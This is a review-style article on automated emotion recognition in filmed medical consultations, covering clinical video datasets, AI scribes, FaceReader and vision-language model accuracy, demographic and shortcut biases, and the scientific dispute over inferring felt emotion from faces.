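# Automated emotion recognition in clinical video: validity, demographic bias and limits

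## Filmed consultations and why software is asked to label emotion in them

Automated emotion recognition is the use of software to judge, from a person's face, voice or words, what emotion that person shows or feels. The software attaches an emotion label, either a word such as "distressed" or a score, to a stretch of recording. Researchers are trying it in medicine because teams in the United States now film ordinary consultations, with the consent of the people in the room, and want to study what patients and clinicians convey to each other beyond their words.

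Empathy, confusion and distress are the labels of most interest in a clinic. Empathy is a clinician's understanding of what a patient is going through and the behaviour that shows the patient this understanding. Confusion can mean that a patient does not follow an explanation, is unsure what to do, or is disoriented by an illness. Distress is suffering, whether from pain, fear or grief, and a patient may show it or hide it.

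### What a filmed visit contains

A filmed visit produces simultaneous video and audio. The video captures faces, posture, gaze and the layout of the room. The audio captures people's words and the pitch, pace and pauses of their speech. Speech recognition software turns the words into a transcript, which a person may correct. Researchers link the recordings and transcript to the patient's electronic health record, which includes diagnoses, medications and notes, and to short surveys completed after the visit. Though short, the surveys are important because they are the only part of the data in which patients rate the visit themselves.

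Trained people can already identify emotion in such recordings, but the work is slow. The best-known scheme is the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS), which dates from 1977. *Modifications to the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) coding scheme*, a 2026 review, explains that a coder assigns every utterance to one of about 40 categories (the count varies slightly between studies), some about the medical task and others, such as expressions of concern, about feelings and the relationship. Coders also give global ratings of the overall mood, which cover qualities such as anxiety, distress and respectfulness, according to *A Profile of Novice and Senior Nurses' Communication Patterns*. In *ConverSense*, a paper on automating the work, each rating covers three to five minutes of the consultation.

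Coding consultations by hand takes considerable labour. For *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care*, a South Korean study, researchers coded about 20,000 utterances by hand, directly from the audio. For *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations*, a single coder with more than ten years' experience did all the coding, and the team had no figures on that coder's consistency when it published its interim analysis. Hand coding therefore depends on experts who are scarce, which makes their consistency hard to check.

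Video takes even longer to code. *Examining Nonverbal Communication in Dyadic Interactions With Virtual Humans* (Perez, Sakakibara and colleagues, 2025) studied medical students talking to animated patients and colleagues on a screen. The trial behind the study produced 840 recordings, most four to eight minutes long. The team coded two-minute segments from 32 pairs, and went through three segments second by second just to settle the codebook. Even eye contact, which requires no judgement about emotion, takes a lot of work to measure. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) needed five trained observers to time it across 169 consultations in Singapore.

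Software could in principle code every minute of every visit, but according to the 2026 review of RIAS, an automated coder can be no better than the scheme it is based on. Software trained on RIAS ratings learns what RIAS coders perceive, and RIAS is mainly a scheme for coding talk.

Researchers cannot rely on the ordinary medical record either, because clinicians' notes and patients' vital signs do not record body language or tone of voice, as Penn Engineering's *New Video Dataset to Advance AI for Health Care* (2025) points out. Clinicians also write their notes largely for billing and regulatory purposes.

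### Observer and the Mayo Clinic recordings

The University of Pennsylvania launched Observer, a collection of filmed primary care visits, in December 2025. In *Observer*, Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues (2025) describe the first 100 visits, with 13 clinicians at four clinics. The collection had reached 110 visits by publication, and the team aimed for 200 by the end of 2026. A 360-degree camera films the room, and the clinician wears a head-mounted camera, as does the patient if willing. Each visit also comes with a transcript, the clinical notes, survey answers from both clinician and patient, and a log of every action in the health record from 24 hours before the visit to 48 hours after it.

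Patients shaped the design of Observer more than the researchers had expected. A group of patients and relatives proposed that patients wear a camera too, and noticed that the original plan had no patient survey. Clinicians disliked seeing themselves on video, so the team gave them a survey instead of having them review their own recordings. This made recruitment easier, but it left Observer without clinicians' moment-by-moment accounts of their consultations.

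Johnson and colleagues approached 210 patients, of whom 129 (61%) agreed, and filmed 100 visits. They conclude that filming did not affect the visits overall. Clinicians noticed an effect in five of the 100 visits, but four of those five were with one physician, who had only six visits filmed and rated the effect as negative. Cameras may bother some people a lot and most people very little. Patients rated their visits at 4.24 out of 5 on average and clinicians at 3.94, which makes the recordings less useful for training a model on unhappy visits.

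None of the components that Johnson and colleagues list is an emotion label. But the open questions in the University of Pennsylvania's *Overview of the OBSERVER Project* include how to analyse micro-expressions (very brief facial movements) and changes of tone, and how to automate "sentiment analysis" as a guide to patients' emotional well-being. AI-4-AI Lab's *The LOOK Pilots* lists five projects that now use the collection. One maps trust between patient and doctor from behaviour, and another tests an AI assessment of patient-centred communication. According to AI-4-AI Lab's *Observer Pilot Awards*, each project has a $20,000 grant that runs to the end of 2026, with presentations due in early 2027. The software that prepares recordings for sharing blurs faces and masks voices, which will make it harder for teams to read faces.

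The Mayo Clinic's project, based in its endocrinology division in Rochester, Minnesota, deals more directly with emotion from the start. *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* (Brito, 2026) describes the protocol. A consumer-grade 360-degree camera on a tabletop films the whole visit. Straight afterwards, the patient completes a tablet survey that includes the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, a validated questionnaire on how empathic the clinician seemed and how satisfied the patient is. Other questions cover whether the visit felt rushed and how burdensome the treatment is.

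The team set its own targets in advance. Recruitment began in January 2025, and by August the results stood as follows.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who consented | over 90% | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Patients who consented | over 50% | 212 of 281 (75%) |
| Visits with a complete or usable video | over 90% | 162 of 212 (76%) |
| Visits with a completed survey | over 90% | 204 of 212 (96%) |
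| Visits with video, survey and health record linked | over 90% | 150 of 212 (71%) |

People were willing to be filmed, but some recordings were lost. Brito attributes the losses to badly placed cameras, flat batteries, visits of unpredictable length and sudden shutdowns, and expects new routines to raise both of the figures that fell short. Until they do, the lost recordings may differ systematically from those that survived, because a battery is more likely to fail in a long visit, and long visits may well be the difficult ones.

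The team plans to use Emotion-Qwen, a model that processes video, sound and text together, to find moments of empathy, confusion or shared understanding, but the design has gaps. The CARE score covers an entire visit, so it can show whether a patient found the clinician empathic but not in which minute. None of the survey's three questionnaires measures a patient's confusion. The project also excludes people with cognitive impairment, people who need an interpreter and people who rely on someone else to manage their care, which removes many of the patients in whom confusion is most likely and matters most. Brito's published results so far cover only feasibility and include no figures on the accuracy of any emotion label.

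### What audio scribes leave out

Software called an ambient scribe already records a great many consultations through a microphone and drafts the clinical notes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how the system captures sound, converts it to digital data, turns that into text and reshapes the text into a document. This process never captures gesture, and it loses tone of voice when sound becomes text.

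Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed the research on AI scribes in 2026. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). They found that the tools miss gestures, facial expressions, movement and emotional affect. Silence, which can signal hesitation or discomfort, does not appear in a transcript, and speech recognition often drops or garbles sounds such as "um" and "hmm" that express uncertainty. STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes* quotes the reviewers calling this a "written language bias".

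It hardly takes a study to show that scribes omit these cues, since the omission follows from how they work. How much harm this does is less certain. The reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and perspectives. A 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, which Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* summarises, makes a similar argument about lost emotional tone and hesitancy, but it doesn't measure the harm either. There is also some evidence of a benefit. When the clinicians whom Tan and Heng observed used a scribe, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the time. Although the scribe left non-verbal behaviour out of the note, it seems to have made it easier for the doctor to look at the patient.

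Clinicians can restore some of the missing material by saying it aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, doctors phrased things to serve both the patient and the scribe. This works well enough for a swollen knee, but saying aloud that a patient looks frightened is a different sort of act.

The gap matters because scribes are now common. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners that Medical Economics cites, 40% were using one. A company that wanted to add emotion labels would have a ready market, and scribes with cameras have already been tested. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) gave pharmacists camera glasses and had them act out 100 interviews about patients' medicines. Google's Gemini model recorded 98% of the details correctly from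 video with sound, against 81% from sound alone. Most of the gain came from one field, the strength and form of the medicine, where accuracy rose from 28% to 97% because the camera could capture what was printed on the box. The researchers did not try to label emotion, which a model would have to infer from a face rather than read from print.

### Four uses and the proof each one needs

How accurate a label must be depends on how people will use it. The University of Pennsylvania's *OBSERVER* page lists research, clinician education, quality assurance and real-time decision support together as purposes, though they require very different evidence.

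Describing a research dataset requires the least validation, because no patient's care depends on any single label. A researcher may want to find the visits in which somebody sounds upset, or to compare clinics on average. A larger sample makes up for random errors in such comparisons, but not for errors that affect one group more than others. If software tends to read older faces as sad, the study will overstate sadness among older patients. The researcher therefore needs a hand-coded subset large enough to reveal both kinds of error.

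In training, a learner acts on labels of single moments, so each label has to be right. The students in the study by Perez and colleagues received automated feedback on their expressions and then repeated the conversation. Across the 32 pairs of recordings, nods rose from 112 to 211 and smiles from 33 to 38. The analysis covered only students who had received the feedback, so practice alone might account for some of the rise. A student can also learn to nod more without understanding anyone better. Validating this use would require some evidence that patients notice a difference. If a label seems wrong, the student and teacher can replay the clip and overrule the software.

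Staff have little time to check an alert during a visit, and many alerts will be false if the distress they are meant to catch is rare. If 50 in every 1,000 patients are in distress that the clinician has missed, and software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else, staff would receive 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Finding out whether that trade is worth making requires running the system in a working clinic and recording what staff do with the alerts, because a laboratory score cannot show this. Neither the Observer paper nor the Mayo Clinic protocol reports such a trial.

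Software that writes emotion labels into the medical record needs the strongest evidence, because the label outlasts the visit and clinicians who never met the patient may act on it. AI scribes still make errors when recording what was said. In a 2026 evaluation that Medical Economics describes, 94.7% of 356 sampled notes had no significant error, yet physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they reviewed and invented content in 11.5%. A doctor can check a doubtful drug name against the prescription, but has no comparable way to check a month-old entry that a patient "appeared distressed". The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads the draft before signing, but Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that anyone reads the fiftieth note attentively after 49 perfect ones. His institution has no technical means of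 confirming that a physician has read a note.

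## How models turn video, voice and transcripts into emotion labels

Suppose a camera in a clinic records ten seconds of a patient just after she hears that her treatment isn't working. She waits two seconds, gives a brief, tight smile and says quietly, "I'm fine. It's just a lot to take in." A doctor in the room would probably notice that the smile doesn't fit the rest. Software can analyze her face, her voice, the transcript or all three. Each method discards part of the recording before it produces an emotion label, and the methods can easily produce different labels.

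### From a face to a list of probabilities

At 25 frames per second, the clip contains 250 still images. Facial software first searches each image for a face and draws a box around it. If the patient turns to her husband or puts a hand over her mouth, the software may find no face, and those frames drop out of the analysis. The analysis also excludes everything outside the box, including her hands, her posture and the doctor's expression.

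The software then places landmarks, which are points on facial features such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. The distances between them change as the face moves. Many programs also rotate and scale the face to a standard position so that a tilted head isn't measured as a lopsided mouth. This makes the measurements more reliable but removes the tilt, which may have been a sign of emotion.

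Many programs next score action units, the numbered facial muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Trained coders rate each unit from 0 (no movement) to 5 (maximum). Action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips up and action unit 6 raises the cheeks. Together they make up the standard expression of happiness. The expression of sadness includes a raised inner brow (unit 1), a lowered brow (unit 4) and lip corners pulled down (unit 15). Action units describe only the expression shown. Inferring an emotion from them requires a theory of which movements belong to which emotion, and psychologists dispute that theory.

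The last step is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples. It gives every emotion on its list a raw score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of an emotion = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over every emotion on the list

Suppose the software chooses among three labels and scores a patient's smile 2 for happiness, 1 for neutral and 0 for sadness. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. This gives 67% for happiness, 24% for neutral and 9% for sadness, so the software outputs "happiness".

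The percentages always add up to 100, so a patient whose emotion is missing from the list still gets a label from the list. The percentages also depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0, so a face that matches no emotion well can still be labelled 67% happy. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the patient is happy unless someone has checked that labels issued at 67% are right about 67% of the time.

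The software still has to reduce 250 sets of percentages to one label for the clip. Averaging them almost erases a half-second smile, which fills only 12 or 13 frames. Using the highest value from any frame preserves the smile, but it also preserves an error in a single frame.

### FaceReader 7 against trained coders

FaceReader, a commercial program from Noldus, works broadly this way. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019) tested version 7 in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*. The program finds the face, then runs two analyses in parallel. One is a classifier based on 500 key points and trained on more than 1,000 hand-coded expressions, and the other is a deep neural network that looks for patterns in the image. The program merges the two results into an emotion label. A separate module scores 20 of the 44 action units,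 though the manual doesn't explain how.

Automated coding is attractive because it saves time. A human coder needs about 100 hours of training for FACS certification and can then spend up to two hours coding one minute of video. FaceReader processed all 480 of the study's short clips in about 90 minutes.

Each clip showed one of 80 people posing one of six emotions. The table gives the share that FaceReader labelled as the person intended.

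| Posed emotion | Labelled as intended | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | none |
| Surprise | 87.5% | fear (7.5%) |
| Anger | 83.8% | sadness (7.5%) |
| Disgust | 76.3% | happiness (17.5%) |
| Sadness | 75% | anger (15%) |
| Fear | 51.3% | surprise (32.5%) |

FaceReader's average accuracy was 79%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Calibrating the program to each person's neutral face raised the average only to 80%. It did worst on fear and sadness, probably the two emotions tested that a clinic would most want to find. People also confuse posed fear with surprise, and Skiendziel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human accuracy on fear ranged from 39% to 90%.

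FaceReader did less well on the action units. Its agreement with the human coders averaged 0.63 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when software misses a movement and when it reports one that isn't there. Eleven of the 20 units passed 0.70, the level a person must reach for certification. The two human coders agreed with each other at 0.83. FaceReader scored 0.97 on parted lips but only 0.11 on the dimpler, a tightening of the mouth corners.

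The comparison put FaceReader at a slight disadvantage because the coders scored a single still image from the peak of each expression, whereas FaceReader's score was its highest at any point in the clip. FaceReader reported closed eyes in 355 of the 480 clips, probably because a blink was enough, while the coders reported them in one. It also reported raised lip corners in 202 clips, compared with the coders' 96, and brief movements may explain some of that difference too. A team that takes peak values from a long consultation will pick up many blinks and passing mouth movements.

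The sample limits these results more than the scoring does. All 80 people were white, with an average age of 22.6. They took off their jewellery, moved their hair out of their faces and sat facing the camera between two panel lights. They practised in a mirror, copied reference photographs and repeated any expression that didn't match. The researchers also left "neutral" out of the possible answers, because every clip began and ended with a neutral face. In a consultation, a face may be close to neutral for minutes at a time, and the study did not measure how often FaceReader would assign an emotion to such a face.

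Skiendziel and colleagues consider the accuracy they measured a probable upper bound, and advise pilot tests for other kinds of people and recordings. The Mayo Clinic's 360-degree camera, for instance, records the whole room, so a patient's face takes up far less of the picture than in their study. Noldus has since released newer versions of the software, which may be more accurate, but it is still uncertain whether their accuracy would hold for other kinds of recordings.

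### What the voice adds

A typical recording for speech software stores 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, or 160,000 for the clip. The software first has to identify who is speaking, or it will mix the doctor's voice into the patient's scores. It then cuts the sound into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds and estimates the pitch and loudness in each. From these it calculates averages and ranges, along with timing measures such as the speed of speech and the length of pauses. These measures capture the patient's two-second silence and how quietly she answered, both of which a transcript loses.

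Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the patient usually talks. A slow, quiet answer may be normal for that patient, and ten seconds of speech are not enough to tell. Loudness also depends on the distance to the microphone, so a patient who leans back in the chair sounds quieter on the recording without any change of mood.

Newer systems learn their own features instead of relying on a fixed list. Engineers first train a neural network on many hours of unlabelled speech, often by hiding short stretches of sound and having the network predict them. They then train a classifier on a smaller set of recordings labelled by emotion, and its output usually goes through softmax as before. Learned features can capture qualities that pitch and loudness miss, such as breathiness, but it's hard to tell what any single feature represents. Learned features also carry information about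 accent, age and health. If the angry speakers in the training recordings shared an accent, the classifier may treat that accent as a sign of anger.

### What the transcript adds

Only the transcript contains what the patient is worried about. Speech recognition software reduces the clip to the words "I'm fine. It's just a lot to take in". A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and represents each as a list of numbers. It adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding tokens, so "fine" followed by "a lot to take in" gets different numbers from "fine" in "the weather is fine". A classifier can then assign probabilities to a list of emotions, or a chat model can write a label in reply to a prompt.

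Punctuation can distort emotion labels because it is added by the speech recognition software or the person who corrects the transcript, not by the patient. In a Leiden thesis on oncology, punctuation drove the "anger" labels. "I'm fine." and "I'm fine!" may be two transcriptions of the same sound, so a hospital that switched transcription software could see its rate of "anger" labels change even if its patients stayed the same. Researchers can easily check for this by removing or changing the punctuation and running the model again.

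### Combining the streams

The simplest method is to calculate probabilities separately for each stream and average them. The table continues the invented example, using the face results from the softmax calculation and made-up figures for the voice and transcript.

| | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Voice | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Transcript | 10% | 40% | 50% |
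| Average, equal weights | 29% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Average, face weighted one half and the others one quarter each | 38.5% | 29.5% | 32% |

When the face, voice and transcript have equal weight, the combined label is "sadness". If the face counts for half, the label becomes "happiness", although nothing about the patient has changed. Neither label shows that the face and voice suggest different emotions, which a doctor would notice. Researchers can keep this information by storing the results for each source alongside the combined label.

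Other systems combine the measurements from all the streams before classifying them. A classifier can then learn that a smile means something different with a falling voice than with a lively one, if the training data include enough examples of both. The streams must line up in time, and the designers need a rule for visits in which a stream is missing because the patient wore a mask or the camera failed.

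Adding more types of input doesn't always improve emotion labels. In *Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku scenes of people talking, as images alone, dialogue alone or both. The images somewhat impaired recognition of basic emotions, improved recognition of compound ones and made no significant difference to reasoning about emotions. Both models are several generations old, so the exact pattern may not hold today. Comparing each type of input alone with the combination is still sensible, because it would show a clinic whether it needs to film faces.

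### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. It doesn't need landmarks or action units. Software picks frames from the clip, often one per second. The model divides each frame into small patches and converts them into tokens, which it processes together with the prompt. The prompt typically includes a list of permitted emotions and an instruction to choose one. The model generates its answer token by token.

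At one frame per second, the model receives 10 of the clip's 250 frames. This sampling misses a half-second smile half the time and a quarter-second smile three-quarters of the time. Many vision-language models also take no audio, so they can't analyze the patient's voice.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) compares eight vision language models with two specialised video classifiers, HiCMAE and MAE-DFER. It tests the models on two public video collections, MAFW with 11 emotions and DFEW with seven, using an equal number of videos for each emotion. The table shows the share of correct labels for the classifiers and four of the eight models.

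| Model | 11 emotions (MAFW) | 7 emotions (DFEW) |
|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialised classifier) | 44.0% | 62.1% |
| MAE-DFER (specialised classifier) | 39.2% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.1% | 58.4% |
| EmotionQwen | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.3% | 46.1% |
| Guessing | 9.1% | 14.3% |

The paper's title is too sweeping for these results. The openly available models do score lower than the classifiers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both classifiers on DFEW. On MAFW, it came within a percentage point of MAE-DFER and had a higher F1 score. Gemini was not trained on either collection, whereas the classifiers had learned from other videos in them.

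The Mayo Clinic team plans to use EmotionQwen, a model designed for emotion, but it did worse on both collections than Qwen3-VL, a general model. The team will also give EmotionQwen sound and transcripts, which may improve its results.

### Rare emotions and the order of frames

Agarwal and colleagues trace the errors partly to a shortage of rare emotions in the models' training data. Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 score of 0.54 for happiness but 0.07 for disappointment and zero for helplessness. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse, which suggests that the errors come from defaulting to the common label, not just from similarity between the two expressions.

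Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as a substitute. The models did better on emotions with more common English names, with a correlation of about 0.8 for both Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL. This is suggestive at best, because it rests on 11 emotions, and emotions with rarer names may also be harder for anyone to recognise from a face. A training experiment gives better evidence. When the team retrained Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos with equal numbers for each emotion, it spread its labels more evenly and improved on the rare emotions.

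Specialised classifiers are also weak on rare emotions, so rarity doesn't explain why vision-language models would trail them. HiCMAE scored 0.69 for happiness, 0.16 for disappointment and 0.04 for helplessness. Gemini scored 0.26 for disappointment, higher than either classifier. For a clinic, this shared weakness matters more than any gap between the two kinds of model, because seriously ill patients have good reason to feel helpless or disappointed and none of these models can reliably label either emotion.

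The specialised classifiers relied more on the order of frames than the vision-language models did. When the researchers shuffled the frames of each video, the classifiers' F1 fell by about 15%, while Gemini's fell by about 4% and Qwen2.5-VL's hardly changed. The vision-language models were treating a video largely as an unordered set of images, so they would give much the same label to a patient whose smile turns into a frown as to one whose frown turns into a smile.

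Supplying more frames doesn't solve this. Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen improved as the rate rose from one frame per second to five, then declined, and at the highest rates did worse than at one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the decline to the many nearly identical images. They had the model describe the facial movement between the sampled frames, then gave it those descriptions along with the frames. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 27.3% to 30.9% on MAFW and from 46.1% to 49.0% on DFEW. They take the gain as evidence that the model had been missing very brief expressions between frames, but the descriptions also cover slower movements, so the gain could have come from either.

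Scores for other models depend heavily on the test. *MME-Emotion*, a 2026 benchmark of more than 6,000 video clips, found that the best of 20 models recognised emotions only 39.3% of the time. General models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as models with extra training on emotion, such as R1-Omni. On EmoBench-M, which also covers conversations and more complex social situations, the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 70.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 66.5. These scores may be higher partly because the models are newer and partly because the questions are easier, since some in EmoBench-M offer only two possible answers. A hospital can't use either benchmark to predict how well a model will do on the hospital's own recordings.

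### Teeth and eyebrows as shortcuts

A model can reach the right label for a poor reason. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts in ten vision-language models, using 3,500 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet, with 500 for each of seven emotions. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 52.6% correct against 43.9% for a specialised classifier. (The main text calls the model GPT-4o, but the appendix identifies it as the smaller version.) A general model may have come out ahead partly because still photographs have no frame order to interpret. Some of the models' training data may also have included these photographs.

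An annotator marked whether teeth were visible in each face. GPT-4o-mini averaged 56% across the seven emotions when they were visible and 45% when they were not, and the specialised classifier fell from 46% to 39%. These gaps prove little by themselves, because bared teeth usually come with a stronger expression, which anyone would find easier to label.

When GPT-4o-mini reported visible teeth that weren't there, its average across the emotions dropped to 33%. It labeled most of these faces "happiness", including every surprised one. Teeth are a reasonable cue for happiness in this collection, where 378 of the 500 happy faces show teeth and only 112 of the neutral ones do. They would be a much worse cue in a clinic, where people also bare their teeth in pain and smile out of politeness.

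Tsangko and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to list the features of each face and rate how positive the emotion was, from −1 to 1. In a statistical model of those ratings, raised eyebrows were associated with a rating 0.64 higher, and visible teeth with one only 0.08 higher. This is odd because in FACS, raised brows are associated with surprise and fear, and a raised inner brow with sadness.

The prompt may have contributed to this result. Its only sample answer described a happy face with raised eyebrows and fully visible teeth and rated it 0.85, and the model may have copied that pattern. The model also described the features itself, in the same reply as the ratings, so the close fit between them shows that the replies were consistent, but not which parts of the image produced them. A direct test would be to change only the teeth or the eyebrows in a photograph and see whether the label changes.

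The same prompt told the model, "Do not refuse to answer", and asked for its best prediction if it was uncertain. This suits a benchmark, where every question needs an answer. In a clinic, it would produce a confident-looking label even for a patient whose face was turned away or half in shadow, and nobody reading the label later would know that the face had been hard to see.

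## Emotion shown, emotion perceived and emotion felt

The label "frightened" can mean three things when applied to a patient. It can describe the expression shown, which is visible or audible behaviour such as wide eyes or a shaking voice. It can describe the emotion perceived, meaning that people watching would judge the patient to be frightened. Or it can describe the emotion felt, meaning that the patient is frightened. A label can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, as three invented patients illustrate.

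| Patient | Shown expression | What an observer may perceive | What the patient feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man greets the surgeon before his operation | A smile | Happiness | Fear |
| A woman learns that her biopsy is clear | Tears | Sadness | Relief |
| A man works out how to use an insulin pen | A scowl | Anger | Concentration |

Software that outputs "smile" for the man awaiting his operation describes his face correctly. The output "happy" would match what many observers perceive but not what he feels. "Frightened" would match what he feels, although nothing in his face supports it.

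*A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, a 2026 paper, points out that the word "expression" implies that an emotion caused the face to move, although observers can directly see only the movement. Software, too, can directly detect only the movement.

Each claim also needs its own reference standard. A trained FACS coder can check the shown expression, and a panel of observers can establish the perceived emotion. The standard for felt emotion is usually the patient's own report, which is imperfect too. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that people may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Developers mostly use observers' labels because it is easier to hire observers than to collect self-reports, and because observers, like a model, have only outward behaviour to go on, as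 *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains. A model trained on these labels learns to predict perceived emotion, even if its maker advertises it as detecting feelings.

Perceived and felt emotion can differ widely. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions people reported during customer-service conversations with the labels outside annotators chose. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.21. When people reported relief, annotators were more likely to choose gratitude or joy. On average, more than 70% of the labels for relief, fear and admiration came from the participant alone.

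Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, studied the problem concentration poses for recognising emotion in people working with robots. Observers watched 36 clips of people making a wooden bird feeder with a robot's help and described the emotions in a sentence or two. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the same clips, and its descriptions were close in meaning to theirs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.860 out of a maximum of 1. In a second experiment, 40 people packed bags of sweets with a robot that sometimes stopped too far away, and described their own feelings. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and theirs was only 0.693.

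Hong and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the difference between observed and felt emotion. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, and people describe their own feelings in different words than an onlooker would. The scale is also hard to interpret, because a simpler system with outputs as bare as "neutral person" scored 0.771 against the observers. When Gemini had to pick a single emotion word, it was not statistically significantly better than that system's face classifier, so much of its advantage came from describing the scene.

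### The four premises behind reading emotion from a face

Paul Ekman, one of the two psychologists behind FACS, developed the theory behind the six emotion labels that facial software commonly uses. From cross-cultural research, he argued that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise are basic emotions with universally recognisable expressions, and that more complex emotions are combinations of them, as *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 review, recounts. To get from a face to a feeling, software needs four things to be true:

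1. Distinct emotions exist.
2. Each emotion tends to produce its own expression.
3. That expression rarely occurs without the emotion.
4. Observers or models can detect the expression.

If all four hold, a fearful face is good evidence of fear. Barrett and colleagues call inferring the emotion from the face a reverse inference, because it reasons from an effect back to its supposed cause. They add that the link between face and emotion has to hold across different people and situations. After reviewing the research on Ekman's six emotions, they concluded that people make the predicted faces more often than chance, but not consistently or distinctively enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

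### Whether emotions are distinct states

Barrett and colleagues cite meta-analyses, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no pattern of heart rate, breathing or sweating that reliably identifies one emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Single studies often find a pattern in the body or the brain, but other teams fail to reproduce it. This is evidence against the view that emotions such as fear and anger are distinct states of the body, though Barrett and colleagues allow that current instruments may be too crude to tell them apart.

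Theorists disagree about what this variation means. Basic emotion theorists attribute it to outside influences, such as cultural norms or people's efforts to control their emotions. Constructionists, including Barrett, regard it as part of what emotions are. In their view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes with no common core. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 constructionist paper, cites growing evidence of extreme variation between people and within the same person.

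A clinician can ask a patient "Are you afraid?" without settling this dispute. "Afraid" and "angry" mean different things to people, and the answer can guide care whichever theory is right. The dispute matters more for what software can achieve. If variation in how people express an emotion is noise around a typical expression, more recordings and better cameras should help a model find the pattern. If variation is the norm, the model also needs information about the situation and the person.

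*Mapping the Passions*, by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, replies to Barrett's review. It argues that testing six emotions does not test everything a face can reveal, and that researchers should map many more emotions onto combinations of face, body and voice. Hume AI, a company that Cowen founded and that sells emotion-recognition software, describes its own study of this kind in *Publication in iScience*. The study involved more than 13,000 people in six countries and 4,659 images of faces, and offered raters up to 48 emotions to choose from.

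A longer list of emotions could include relief, the right label for the woman who cries at her biopsy result. But each added emotion needs its own evidence, and there is much less evidence on emotions outside the basic six. Barrett and colleagues cite a search of a psychology database that found more than 700 entries on facial expression and the six basic emotions, but fewer than 70 when the search used love, shame, contempt, hate, interest, distress and guilt instead. Distress is therefore among the less studied emotions. Asking raters to choose among 48 words also still measures perceived emotion, however many raters take part.

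### How often a felt emotion produces the predicted face

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the available studies in three meta-analyses. When they counted only full expressions scored with FACS, the predicted face accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13, or about one episode in eight. Including partial expressions raised this to 0.23. The correlation between emotion intensity and expression intensity averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

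*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on their work, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. According to the comment, the association is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in the field. It also objects to some of the exclusions, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness, and suggests that a fuller set of studies would show a stronger link.

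Both sides have a point because they judge the numbers by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, but it leaves 91% of the variation in expression unexplained (1 − 0.30²). At a rate of 0.13 or 0.23, a calm face is not a reason for a clinician to stop asking about fear.

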